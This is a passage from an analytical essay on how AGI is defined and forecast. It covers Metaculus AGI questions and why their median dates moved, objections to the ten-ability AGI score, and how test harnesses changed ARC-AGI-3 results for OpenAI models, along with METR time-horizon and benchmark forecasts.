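| Long-term memory retrieval | recalling facts fluently without inventing any | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | understanding and making images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | speech, rhythm, music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | reading, simple sums, reaction time | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The tasks for long-term memory storage include summarising a story from the day before and formatting a balance sheet to a standard explained earlier in the week. None of the weak question's tests requires a system to remember anything from one day to the next, unless it takes more than a day to learn the Atari game.

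The detailed scores also show gaps in ability that a single exam mark can hide. GPT-4 easily met the SAT criterion, but Hendrycks and colleagues gave it full marks for arithmetic and none for geometry, which the SAT also tests. They gave it full marks for commonsense, the ability that the Winograd schemas were meant to test.

Matuschak, who called GPT-4 "amnesiac", agrees with Hendrycks and colleagues that it had no lasting memory. He counts it as an AGI with a serious defect, while they place it about a quarter of the way to AGI, so their disagreement is mostly about the label.

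Developers work around the missing memory by giving the model a long record of earlier work with each request, or by letting it search for facts it might otherwise invent. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they create a brittle illusion of generality. They think long records take a lot of computation and stop working on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

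But people also keep diaries and look things up, and we don't usually call their intelligence an illusion because of it. A more useful question is whether the workarounds are good enough. Someone could test this by giving a model that can keep notes and a new employee the same job for a month, then checking whether the model kept making mistakes that the employee had learned to avoid.

In October 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within the next year. It is unclear whether anyone has since scored a newer model. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still relies on the original paper's figures. Astra would probably gain at least a point for on-the-spot reasoning, because it had to infer unstated rules from feedback in ARC-AGI-3, and GPT-5 got nothing for that skill.

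### Objections to the ten-ability score

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to adding up the ten scores, because strength in one area can then offset a complete lack of ability in another. (The paper gives GPT-5's total as 58%, but the published scores add up to 57%.) Hendrycks and colleagues accept part of this objection. They warn that a system could score 90% with no long-term memory, and recommend publishing all ten scores.

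A stricter alternative to averaging the ten scores is to multiply them and take the tenth root, so that a zero on any one makes the overall score zero. GPT-4 and GPT-5 would then both score 0%, and the measure would show no progress between them.

The weights are also a matter of choice. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory of human abilities but gives half the total to the senses and movement. A system with perfect scores for reasoning and language and none for movement would get 50%, while Hendrycks and colleagues' method could give it 100%. This disagreement over weights is the same as the one over whether the strong question should include a model car.

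*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the ten-ability definition with one advantage. Psychologists had settled the list of abilities before the argument about AI began, so nobody can quietly drop the ones a favoured model lacks. But it criticises the definition for not saying whether a system may rely on a person's prompts. It also notes that the definition measures coverage of many areas, which is different from coping with new conditions.

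The argument about exams also applies to the list of ten abilities. Psychologists derived the list from correlations between people's test scores, and machines' scores don't seem to correlate in the same way. A machine may lack an ability that no human test measures because all people have it. Hendrycks and colleagues ask graders to judge whether a system can do a task, not just whether it passes a particular set of questions, and to reword questions in case the model has seen them. These precautions are sensible, but they don't test for abilities missing from the list.

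The standard may also be too high. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a score of 100% describes a highly proficient person who has mastered all ten areas, not anyone with a degree. By Chen and his co-authors' reasoning, many generally intelligent people would not meet that standard.

### Who moved the goalposts

After Nvidia's chief executive declared on 6 September 2026 that AGI had arrived, Marcus complained that the executive had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus is one of 33 co-authors of *A Definition of AGI*, but in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the consultancy Forrester complains that he then shifted the debate to ten tasks from a bet, some of which look more like superintelligence.

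The dates don't fit this very well. Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, agreed on the ten tasks on 30 December 2024, about ten months before the definition came out and long before Astra. In September 2026, Marcus believed that no AI had yet managed any of them.

Forrester's case is stronger on the content of the tasks. They include following the plot of a new film, which most adults can do, but also writing Pulitzer-calibre books and making Nobel-calibre discoveries. Requiring such books and discoveries for AGI would set a standard that almost no person meets.

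Many of the doubts predate the results, and critics who never accepted a test as proof of AGI aren't moving the goalposts when they reject it now. Forecasters complained in 2020 that the weak question's criteria weren't what people meant by AGI. Hofstadter predicted in 2011 that engineers would solve Winograd's puzzles without making progress on language. The superforecasters surveyed after the 2022 tournament expected machines to pass a similar list of tests well before they could replace human workers. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI.

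Some of the Winograd challenge's designers did change their minds. After programs had solved its puzzles, they decided that the puzzles didn't require common sense. Whether that is unfair depends on the purpose of the test. Changing the rules after somebody wins is cheating if the test decides who gets a prize. But a test meant to detect an ability is more like a medical test, which doctors are right to replace when they find that it gives false positives.

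Still, someone who replaces every test as soon as a machine passes it can never be proved wrong. ARC Prize says that its tests have to advance as AI does. Changing the tests helps researchers find the remaining gaps, but a forecasting question needs fixed conditions. A critic is more convincing if she has committed in advance to a result that would change her mind, as Marcus did with his bet.

People who believe that AGI is here, or nearly here, also shift between meanings. Daniel Story points out on Daily Nous that the *Nature* essay defines general intelligence by what humans can do, then calls it bias when critics include control of the body. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the essay switches from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if they were the same. OpenAI has used at least two definitions of AGI, one in its Charter about economically valuable work and another that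 reads "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". An expert in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree* asks which humans the second definition refers to and what the systems must be smarter at.

### How many people think AGI exists

People who deny that AGI has arrived are easy to find, but it is hard to tell what share of researchers or the public they represent. It is unclear whether any poll in 2025 or 2026 asked either group whether AGI had arrived. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a report on a September 2026 poll of Americans, covers harm, jobs and how fast AI should develop, but not whether AGI exists.

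The best indirect evidence of experts' views comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of April and May 2026. The median expert expected that if most of the panel came to agree this century that AGI exists, they would do so in about 2050. Few of the experts can have thought that most of their colleagues would already say it existed. But the survey used a very demanding definition of AGI and took place months before Astra came out.

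There is little evidence of what the wider public thinks. In November 2025, traders on Manifold put the chance of AGI before 2026 at about 1%. Most of the philosophers who commented on the *Nature* essay at Daily Nous were critical, though at least one found it convincing. People with objections are also more likely to comment. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president believes the company has reached AGI but leaves users to decide whether Astra qualifies.

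In the spring of 2026, therefore, most informed people probably did not think AGI had arrived. This is less certain for the weeks since Astra's launch. A poll would help only if it defined AGI, since the same person could answer yes under Matuschak's definition and no under the Charter's.

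## What the forecast dates measured

No good poll shows how many people think AGI exists, so people often use the Metaculus medians to judge how close it is. In the winter of 2024–25 the weak question's median was October 2026. By July 2026 it was August 2028, although AI models had become far more capable. If the median measured how near machines were to AGI, it should have moved to an earlier date.

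Forecasters on the weak question have to predict when somebody will publish a result that satisfies its last condition, so the date they predict can move later even as AI improves.

### Both series since 2020

The table compares the two questions. Its figures for early 2020, spring 2022 and spring 2023 come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. Leong (2022), in *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*, reported the fall to 2036, and a commenter on the post gave the figures for August 2020 and October 2021. New Savanna's *The end of the world is getting nearer [October 30, 2027]* (2022) records the weak question's date eight times in 2022. Most of the later figures come from saved copies of the Metaculus pages.

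| Date of reading | Weak question | Strong question | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | not yet open | |
| August 2020 | 2032 | – | |
| October 2021 | 2047 | – | |
| Spring 2022 | October 2042 | mid-2057 | 14.7 |
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 | – | |
| 21 April 2022 | 30 January 2032 | – | |
| 19 June 2022 | 9 January 2029 | – | |
| July 2022 | 21 March 2029 | 28 June 2036 | 7.3 |
| September 2022 | – | 30 July 2043 | |
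| 31 October 2022 | – | 2040 | |
| 9 December 2022 | 30 October 2027 | – | |
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | 5.8 |
| Probably 2024 | 21 October 2027 | 31 July 2032 | 4.8 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 14 October 2026 | 4 April 2030 | 3.5 |
| June 2025 | 3 February 2027 | July 2033 | 6.4 |
| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | – | |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | – | |
| February 2026 | February 2028 | April 2033 | 5.2 |
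| March 2026 | – | September 2032 | |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | – | |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | – | |
| October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 | 3.2 |

Only about 20 people had answered the weak question when its median was 2050, so the first row means little. The date changed most between spring 2022 and spring 2023, when it moved almost 17 years earlier. The earliest date anyone seems to have noted is 18 October 2025, which the creator of Manifold's "weak AGI" market quoted when he opened it, probably in 2023.

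The date then drifted later. Two undated copies from Metaculus, probably from 2024, show November and October 2027. The date moved earlier again that winter, before the long shift during 2025 and 2026 toward later dates. In July 2025 the Metaculus date was 2 May 2027, and it was about the same at the end of August.

The time remaining until the median forecast date is as informative as the date itself. In the winter of 2024–25, the median was about 22 months away. A year and a half later, in July 2026, it was 25 months away. By October it was 11 months away.

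### The last criterion sets the date

Suppose T₁ to T₄ are the dates on which one system becomes able to meet each of the weak question's four criteria. The resolution date is then

max(T₁, T₂, T₃, T₄) + D

where D is the demonstration delay, the time between a system becoming able to meet the criteria and someone publishing a test that counts.

Suppose a line of models becomes able to pass the exam in 2023, the pronoun puzzles in 2024, the game in 2026 and the conversation in 2027. If nobody tries all four on one model until 2028, the question resolves that year. The date would be the same if the models could have passed the exam in 2021.

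Forecasters don't know these dates in advance, so progress on the easy criteria does affect their forecasts. Suppose a forecaster thinks that by a certain year AI has a 0.8 chance of being able to pass the exam, 0.8 for the puzzles, and 0.5 each for the conversation and the game. If she treats the four as independent, the chance that AI can meet all of them by then is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.16. Then a model passes the exam and the puzzles. Those two chances become 1, and the joint chance rises to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Her forecast rises by more than half, though she hasn't changed her mind about the conversation or the game.

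Now suppose she realises that somebody must also test the capable model in time, and she puts the chance of that at 0.6. Her forecast drops to 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15, slightly below where it began.

The median date also comes sooner when fewer criteria remain. If four equally hard and independent criteria remain, the chance of meeting all of them reaches 50% only in the year when each has about an 84% chance of being met. If two remain, each needs only about a 71% chance.

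Real criteria are not independent, because the same advances help with several at once. At the other extreme, the four tests might differ only in how much general progress they require, so any model good enough for the game and the conversation would also pass the exam and the puzzles. The easy tests then add no further constraint, so the joint chance is 0.5 from the start. If a model passes the easy tests and the forecaster's view of the hard ones doesn't change, her forecast stays at 0.5.

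She may have reason to change that view. Her original figures left a 0.2 chance that progress would be too slow even for the easy criteria. Meeting those criteria rules this out, so the chance of meeting the rest rises from 0.5 to 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625. This is an increase of a quarter, compared with more than half in the independent case, and all of it comes from learning something about the hard criteria.

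The weak question seems to lie between these extremes. GPT-4 did well on the exam and the pronoun puzzles at the same time, which suggests that results on text-based tests rise together, but the game lagged by more than three years.

### Waiting for someone to run the test

One forecaster on the weak question said his main doubt was how long it would take someone to demonstrate a qualifying system once it was possible. He thought the delay could be long because building one system for both language and games might never become an exciting area of research. In May 2022 DeepMind announced Gato, a single network that could chat, play Atari games and control a robot arm. He then moved his date from 2034 to 2026, because he no longer expected the abilities to exist for long before someone combined them.

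Others may have reasoned the same way, since the median date moved up by three years between late April and mid-June. But more than four years after Gato, nobody had published results for all four tests on one system.

Leong (2023), in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, pointed out that the forecasts were for when the public would know about such systems, not when they would exist. The delay between the two matters more as the technical obstacles disappear. A delay of a year or two hardly changed the date when AI was decades from meeting the criteria, but it would account for nearly all the remaining time if a current model could already meet them.

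### Why the date receded

Most of the shift to later forecast dates in 2025 and early 2026 would have happened even if forecasters on Metaculus had kept the same beliefs from the winter of 2024–25 until late February 2026 and only ruled out the dates that had passed. That winter, they put a quarter of their probability before September 2025, a quarter between then and 14 October 2026, and another quarter between that date and 8 May 2029.

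They would lose the first 25 percentage points of probability and, assuming an even spread, about 11 of the next 25. Half of the remaining 64 points fall before August 2028, when the old forecast reached 68%, so that month becomes the new median.

The actual median in February 2026 was February 2028, half a year earlier than the calculated date. For late July 2026, the same calculation gives February 2029, and the actual median was August 2028. The later median therefore doesn't show that forecasters had become more pessimistic about AI. News during those months seems to have moved the date earlier, while the lack of a resolution moved it later by more.

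In October 2026, by contrast, the median was 3 September 2027. Removing the dates that had already passed would have moved it to the spring of 2029, so forecasters, or at least enough of the recent ones, must have changed their minds.

The method is rough. People usually put more weight on the near part of a long range, so the calculated dates are probably somewhat late. A forecaster can also reasonably keep some probability on past dates, because Metaculus would backdate the resolution. Removing the limit on SAT exams should have made the forecast date earlier on its own.

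The median forecast date for the narrower Metaculus question, on learning *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 30 minutes, also moved later, staying six to nine months away. It was 27 July 2025 in a copy of the question from December 2024, 29 January 2026 by about May 2025, and 28 February 2026 by August 2025.

In August 2025, that date on Metaculus was also about 14 months earlier than the site's median for the weak question. The gap is consistent with the weak question requiring other criteria to be met, and then a demonstration, before it can resolve.

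### What the fall of 2022 and 2023 reflected

The median forecast date can move earlier because AI has met some easy criteria, because forecasters expect faster progress on the hard ones, because they have started to read the question more loosely, or because they think AGI in the ordinary sense is nearer. Faster expected progress on the hard criteria and a nearer expected date for AGI itself matter most to a reader who wants to know about AGI, but the median alone doesn't show which of these reasons moved it.

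The weak question's median had its largest fall between April and June 2022, from about 2042 to early 2029. Easy criteria explain little of that fall, since the first clear pass by a general-purpose model, GPT-4's SAT result, came in March 2023. That result may explain part of the median's later fall from October 2027 to January 2026.

A change in expected progress fits the timing of the drop better. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022) lists three results that had come out shortly before it: the image generator DALL-E 2, Google's language model PaLM, and Chinchilla, which suggested that developers could get better models from the same computing power. But the post considers none of them a bigger surprise than GPT-3, and calls it strange that they had halved the forecast time remaining.

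He worried that another explanation was an information cascade, in which people adopt each other's opinions and then treat the agreement as evidence. Many Metaculus users who forecast AI also read the forum LessWrong, where Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, had just published a very pessimistic essay. The essay alarmed people, though it contained little new about dates.

Newcomers could have moved the date without anyone changing their mind. A commenter on Leong's 2022 post noted that the number of forecasters had risen from 284 to 354 in a month. If Metaculus already used its e^√n weights then, and the 70 newcomers had made the 70 latest forecasts, they would have carried about seven-eighths of the weight. Their actual share was presumably smaller, since some existing forecasters updated in the same weeks.

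The date could move without much news. New Savanna recorded a median of November 2032 on the afternoon of 19 April 2022, and by 5:30 the next morning it was 6 February 2032. Copies on Longterm Wiki show that the strong question's date moved from April 2033 to September 2032 over 17 days in early 2026, while the number of comments on the page stayed the same.

In Metaculus' *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020), 81 people predicted what date the site's best forecasters would give for the first AGI. When the question closed on 26 April 2022, the community's answer was May 2035. About nine weeks later, the best forecasters' date was June 2030, which fell outside the middle half of the community's forecast.

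Extrapolating the trend in forecast dates worked no better. A chart in Leong's 2023 post showed the strong question's forecast date moving 5.5 years earlier for every year that passed. A straight line through the data implied that the forecast date would match the current date on 9 October 2025. A line fitted only to the data from 2022 onwards gave 31 October 2023.

### What the gap between the questions adds

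Between spring 2022 and spring 2023, the weak question's date moved almost 17 years earlier and the strong question's almost 26. The strong question has no SAT exam, pronoun puzzles or Atari game, so passes on those tests cannot be the only reason both dates fell. Forecasters had apparently changed their minds about something that both questions depend on, such as the general speed of progress.

This isn't a clean test, because many of the same people forecast both questions, and a shift in their mood would affect both forecasts. GPT-4 had also nearly met the strong question's exam criterion by then.

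Comparing the forecasts in years also exaggerates the strong question's movements, because its forecast covers a much wider range of dates. In the winter of 2024–25, shifting ten percentage points of probability from before the median to after it would have moved the weak question's date by about a year. On the strong question, where the middle half of Metaculus's forecast ran from October 2026 to April 2038, the same shift would have moved the date by more than three years.

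By June 2025 the strong date had moved more than three years later, to July 2033, and the weak date less than four months. A shift of about ten points was enough to move the strong date that far, though someone who saw only that date might have thought forecasters had lost faith in AGI. The reason for the shift is unclear, but the strong question's robot criterion may have contributed, since the weak question has no comparable criterion.

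Both dates moved earlier again between February and October 2026, the strong one by almost two and a half years. That move was probably due to higher expectations of AI in general after Astra's release and the other results of that summer, since Krug's video of *Montezuma's Revenge* can't explain it.

Surveys without a checklist help to show whether people also thought AGI in the ordinary sense was nearer. Katja Grace and her colleagues asked AI researchers when machines would outperform people at every task, and the median answer moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, to 2047. These respondents had no resolution criteria to read loosely, so at least part of the fall on Metaculus probably reflected a belief that AGI was closer. But 2047 was more than 15 years later than either Metaculus median in the spring of 2023. The fall was therefore some evidence about AGI, but the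 Metaculus dates were poor estimates of when it would arrive.

Individual forecasting histories would separate the causes much better. Comparing only people who forecast both before and after April 2022 would remove the effect of newcomers. If the same people also gave a date for each criterion, their answers would show which criterion they expected to be met last, and whether they had changed that date or only marked the other criteria as met.

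### Whether forecasters answer the text or the title

Some forecasters clearly read the criteria, including the one who worried about combining language and games and the Manifold trader who bet NO because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the unified-system clause. In a forum argument over a report that had quoted the weak question's date, one commenter said the date's meaning depended on how much forecasters relied on the exact wording and how much on the question's "vibe". He expected the wording to count for quite a bit. But people who explain their forecasts in comments are probably more careful than average, so their comments don't show whether the rest read the criteria.

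Other people judge the question by what they think its purpose is. In *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, koratkar wrote that the weak question "seems resolved in spirit" since 2020, when GPT-3 and Agent57 came out, and that the Atari criterion was keeping it open. Someone who expects the judges to share this view could forecast an early date without believing that AI will soon meet the written conditions.

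The question's title changed in 2022 or early 2023 while its four criteria stayed the same, but the change doesn't settle whether forecasters went by the title. Those who did should have moved their dates earlier, since "weakly general" sounds easier. Between July and December 2022, the median did fall from March 2029 to October 2027. However, nobody seems to have recorded exactly when the title changed, and ChatGPT's release on 30 November could also explain the fall.

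The Metaculus forecasts were also inconsistent with each other. The copy with a median of 21 October 2027 for the weak AGI question also lists a forecast that the first superintelligent AI would appear 42.2 months after weak AGI, which puts superintelligence in about April 2031. The strong question's median in the same copy was 31 July 2032, so superintelligence would arrive 15 months before the first general AI.

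This is easier to understand if forecasters on the strong question were going by its text and expected to wait for a robot that could assemble a model Ferrari, and for someone to test it. It makes no sense if they were thinking of AGI in the ordinary sense. Many of them may doubt that passing those tests amounts to AGI, as most of the few traders in Manifold's "too weak" market seem to.

Carelessness may also explain part of the inconsistency. Different people answered the two questions, and adding their medians gives only a rough date. Most forecasters are unpaid volunteers with thousands of questions to choose from, and have little reason to check that their answers agree.

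### The case that the fall was justified

So far, the fall seems partly due to wording, mood and newcomers. But the people who brought their dates forward were also right that AI would improve quickly. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts, including his own, with about 18 months of results and found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress.

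| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured in human working time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
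| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Solving a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | Apparently September 2026, though mathematicians have not yet fully checked the proof |

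Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts did better. The heads of AI companies were only a little too optimistic, and things they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. Todd attributes his own early errors partly to uncertainty over whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He had often guessed a figure halfway between the faster and slower trends, but the faster one continued.

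Todd chose which forecasts to discuss and graded them himself. But he had submitted several of them to the Forecasting Research Institute's panel from August 2025 onwards, so he couldn't change those later without anyone noticing. The errors are also large enough that it's hard to attribute them to his choice of forecasts. AI's score on the mathematics problems came within three points of his 2030 forecast more than three years early.

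These results support the forecasters who expected faster progress on the hard criteria. They are weaker evidence about AGI in the ordinary sense, because most concern test scores and revenue. Todd notes that AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment, as he and most other forecasters had expected.

AI was beating these forecasts while the weak question's date receded. Both could happen because developers usually publish a better model's scores on popular tests the day they release it, but nobody does this for the weak question's checklist, and one missing result keeps the question open. A forecaster could have been too cautious about every item in Todd's table and still have given too early a date for the weak question. The community's median in spring 2023 was January 2026, which was too early, since the question had not resolved by then.

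Open Philanthropy describes a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved questions about AI, which found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. Anyone who took that record seriously might have moved their dates later, and the weak question's median reached 2047 that October.

That date now looks much too late. If the judges decide that Astra met every criterion in September 2026, the question will resolve to a date within weeks of the median forecast from the winter of 2024–25. If nobody runs a suitable conversation test until 2029, that forecast will look too early, even if Astra could have passed all along.

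## How question writers responded

A forecasting question is a poor guide to what machines can do if it can stay open for years after a machine could have met its conditions. Since 2020, question writers have tried at least six ways to write better questions, each of which fixes one fault but introduces another.

| Strategy | Example | Fault it repairs | Fault it introduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the text, change the title | The weak question | Readers expect too much of a system that passes | The old tests stay, however dated |
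| Add harder criteria | The strong question | A narrow system could pass | The hardest item, such as a robot, sets the date |
| Rely on one long test | Barnett's long Turing test | Developers can train for a known set of items | Somebody has to organise it, and it rewards imitation |
| Ask experts | The Forecasting Research Institute's panel | Tests can miss what people mean by AGI | The experts' standards may shift |
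| Replace the test each time a machine solves it | ARC-AGI | Tests saturate and leak into training data | There is no finishing line, so no date to forecast |
| Forecast a continuous measure | METR's time horizon | A pass mark gives one answer after years of waiting | No value of the measure means AGI |

Changing a question's title is easy, but the old name tends to remain elsewhere. In a March 2026 copy on Longterm Wiki, the strong question's web address still contains "date of artificial general intelligence", although its title refers only to "general AI".

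Harder criteria work best when the writer knows which weakness should disqualify a system. The Manifold market *Which events will happen before AGI is released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* uses the ten-ability score from *A Definition of AGI* and requires a score above 95%. A system that cannot store new memories could score at most 90%, so it would not qualify. However, someone still has to grade each new model.

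### Replacing the test

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, published the first ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, with one grid in each pair from before some change and the other from after it. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules differ from puzzle to puzzle, so a model has to learn something new each time, whereas an ordinary exam mostly tests what the model has already learned.

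| Version | Task | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Infer a rule from a few grids | – | 75.7% or 87.5% (o3, December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | The same, with harder rules | about 3% (o3, spring 2025) | 95.0% (September 2026, OpenAI's own figure) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Learn unfamiliar games without instructions | 0.50% (March 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

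The first version lasted about five years before a model did well on it. The second lasted at most a year and a half, and the third about six months.

o3 has two scores on the first version because OpenAI ran it once within a cost limit and once with about 170 times as much computing. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different version of the model, and it scored only 53% at its medium setting. A question that asked when "o3" would pass 70% would have needed to specify which o3.

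Metaculus has a question on the highest ARC-AGI-2 score before 2027. The median forecast was 91.4% in March 2026 and 96.5% in October. In October, a quarter of the forecast was still below 94.4%, which is less than OpenAI had already reported. Some of the low forecasts were probably old, and others may have come from people who doubted that a developer's own figure would count.

### Two scores for one model

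ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently a system learns to play games as well as whether it finishes them. Before the launch, ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games. It set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among the players who completed it. A model that finishes but takes far more actions than the baseline scores poorly.

OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, even though people can solve all of them. A score of 100% is therefore well above what an ordinary person would get.

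OpenAI published that estimate in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), after its model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%. OpenAI found that ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI changed the harness to keep the reasoning and to summarise old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games then rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol produced about a sixth as much text.

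OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize found the same effect when it tested Astra. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, where a model keeps only its own notes, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's methods for managing the record.

The harness affected Astra's score more than its reasoning effort did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness, far more than it scored in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

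Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that TNW's own coverage did the same, and that Sol had used the Standard harness. On a like-for-like basis, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, which is still a large improvement in a few months.

Live Science reported another discrepancy. A draft that OpenAI gave reporters before the launch listed 98.6%, but the published page listed 99.9%. Two Stanford researchers attributed this and other changed figures to "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning a test with slightly different settings to find the highest score. ARC Prize's results include both numbers, 98.6% at Astra's maximum reasoning effort and 99.9% at a lower setting, so OpenAI probably just switched to the higher one. That would be a mild case of benchmaxxing, and the difference hardly matters at scores this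 high.

The choice of harness matters much more. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, which treats every company's model alike. OpenAI recommends testing models with the settings its customers use. Both positions are reasonable. But suppose someone had asked in the spring of 2026 when an AI would first score 90% on ARC-AGI-3, without naming a harness. By September, two forecasters could have disagreed about whether it had already happened or was still far off, each citing ARC Prize's own figures.

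### Why a perfect score would not settle it

ARC Prize uses its puzzles to look for a gap between current AI and AGI. There is a gap if people can solve a set of puzzles that a machine can't. A machine that solves them too may still fall short of AGI in ways those puzzles don't test.

This is why ARC Prize, whose games also lack the open-endedness of ordinary work, declined to call Astra AGI. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

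This is a sensible way to run a research programme, but it gives forecasters nothing to aim at.

Chollet has suggested that AGI will have arrived when nobody can any longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. A forecasting question could use this criterion, but its writer would have to decide how long people must fail to devise such tasks before it resolves. It might require that a year pass without anyone publishing a test on which ordinary people average at least 60% and the best model scores below 30%, though this would still depend on people continuing to look for such tests.

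The next tests may not fit this idea well. ARC Prize is considering how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself and the improved system does the same. Most people can't do either on request, so there may be no ordinary human score to compare with.

### Forecasting a number instead of a date

Another approach is to drop the pass mark and ask forecasters to predict how high some measure will be on a given date. Forecasters then get some feedback from every new model, and a slightly wrong forecast scores slightly worse.

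Ajeya Cotra made two forecasts of this kind for the end of 2026. One was about the time horizon measured by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models on tasks, mostly in programming, and records how long each task takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds in half of its attempts. When Cotra wrote, the longest measured horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Her median forecast was 24 hours, and she gave a one-in-five chance that the figure would be under 15 hours.

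By February, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a figure of "at least 16 hours" and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

METR had run out of hard tasks. To estimate the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. If the model completes nearly every task, the estimate depends on a few very long ones, and a single success or failure can change it by hours.

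Cotra had noted that METR would need new tasks to measure even a 24-hour horizon accurately, and she gave about a one-in-five chance that the best horizon would be too long to measure. The leading models of the autumn may well have passed 24 hours, but METR had published no reliable figure by October. Her forecast could therefore be impossible to score, like a badly written yes-or-no question.

The scale also changed. In January 2026 METR changed its set of tasks, which raised the figure for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. In March METR corrected its calculations, which cut the figures for recent models by up to 20%. Someone who had predicted 24 hours on the old scale would need to convert that figure to the new one.

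Cotra's other forecast was about the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number. Epoch AI can add new benchmarks as old ones saturate, so the index has no fixed maximum. When Cotra wrote, the index used 37 benchmarks, and its top score was 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year. Cotra predicted 169 for the end of 2026. Astra reached 167 in September, and the top score would end the year at about 172 if it kept rising at that rate.

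That was a good forecast, but it is hard to interpret because the index has no natural units. Cotra translated 169 into a score of about 85% on the easier tiers of FrontierMath, then guessed that the real figure would be nearer 80%. Todd reports that the best FrontierMath score had reached 94% by September, when the index was still below 169. Epoch AI corrected many of the problems in June, which may explain some of the difference. Even so, people can forecast the same index value and still have very different expectations of what the models will be able to do.

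Neither measure has a value at which AGI begins. A model with a 200-hour horizon on programming tasks would be extremely useful but might still be unable to learn a new job from a colleague.

Cotra also listed five tasks that she thought AI could probably do by the end of 2026 and five that it probably couldn't, and expected to be right on four in each list. One task in the first list was to play *Pokémon*, or a game of similar difficulty, at least as well as a typical ten-year-old. She ruled out special training for the game and any harness that gave more help than an existing public one. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol has beaten *Pokémon FireRed* using only images of the screen, so she may have got that one right. Her rules cover the points disputed over Krug's video better than the weak question's rules do, though she left difficult cases for friends who know AI well to judge.

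In her forecasts for 2025, she overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark, unlike Todd, but badly underestimated the AI companies' revenue. She predicted that it would roughly quadruple, from $4.5 billion to $17 billion, and the official answer was $30.5 billion. A friend later told her that the starting figure should have been about $6.4 billion, which may explain part of the error.

### What Metaculus tried

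Metaculus has also looked for alternatives to a fixed checklist. In an undated forum post, it asked for ideas for an annual event to test the most general AI systems available. The organisers would change the tasks every year and keep them secret until the event, so developers couldn't train for them. The results would rank systems by how general they were instead of sorting them into AGI and not AGI. Forecasters could predict each year's results and find out within twelve months how accurate they were.

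This plan would have fixed several of the weak question's problems, including the lack of anyone to run the tests. A commenter objected that a well-publicised contest would encourage companies to compete for higher scores and so speed up AI development. The commenter said at least three other people connected with the research group Rethink Priorities shared this worry. Metaculus replied that it would not go ahead without thinking carefully about the consequences. It is unclear whether Metaculus ever held the contest.

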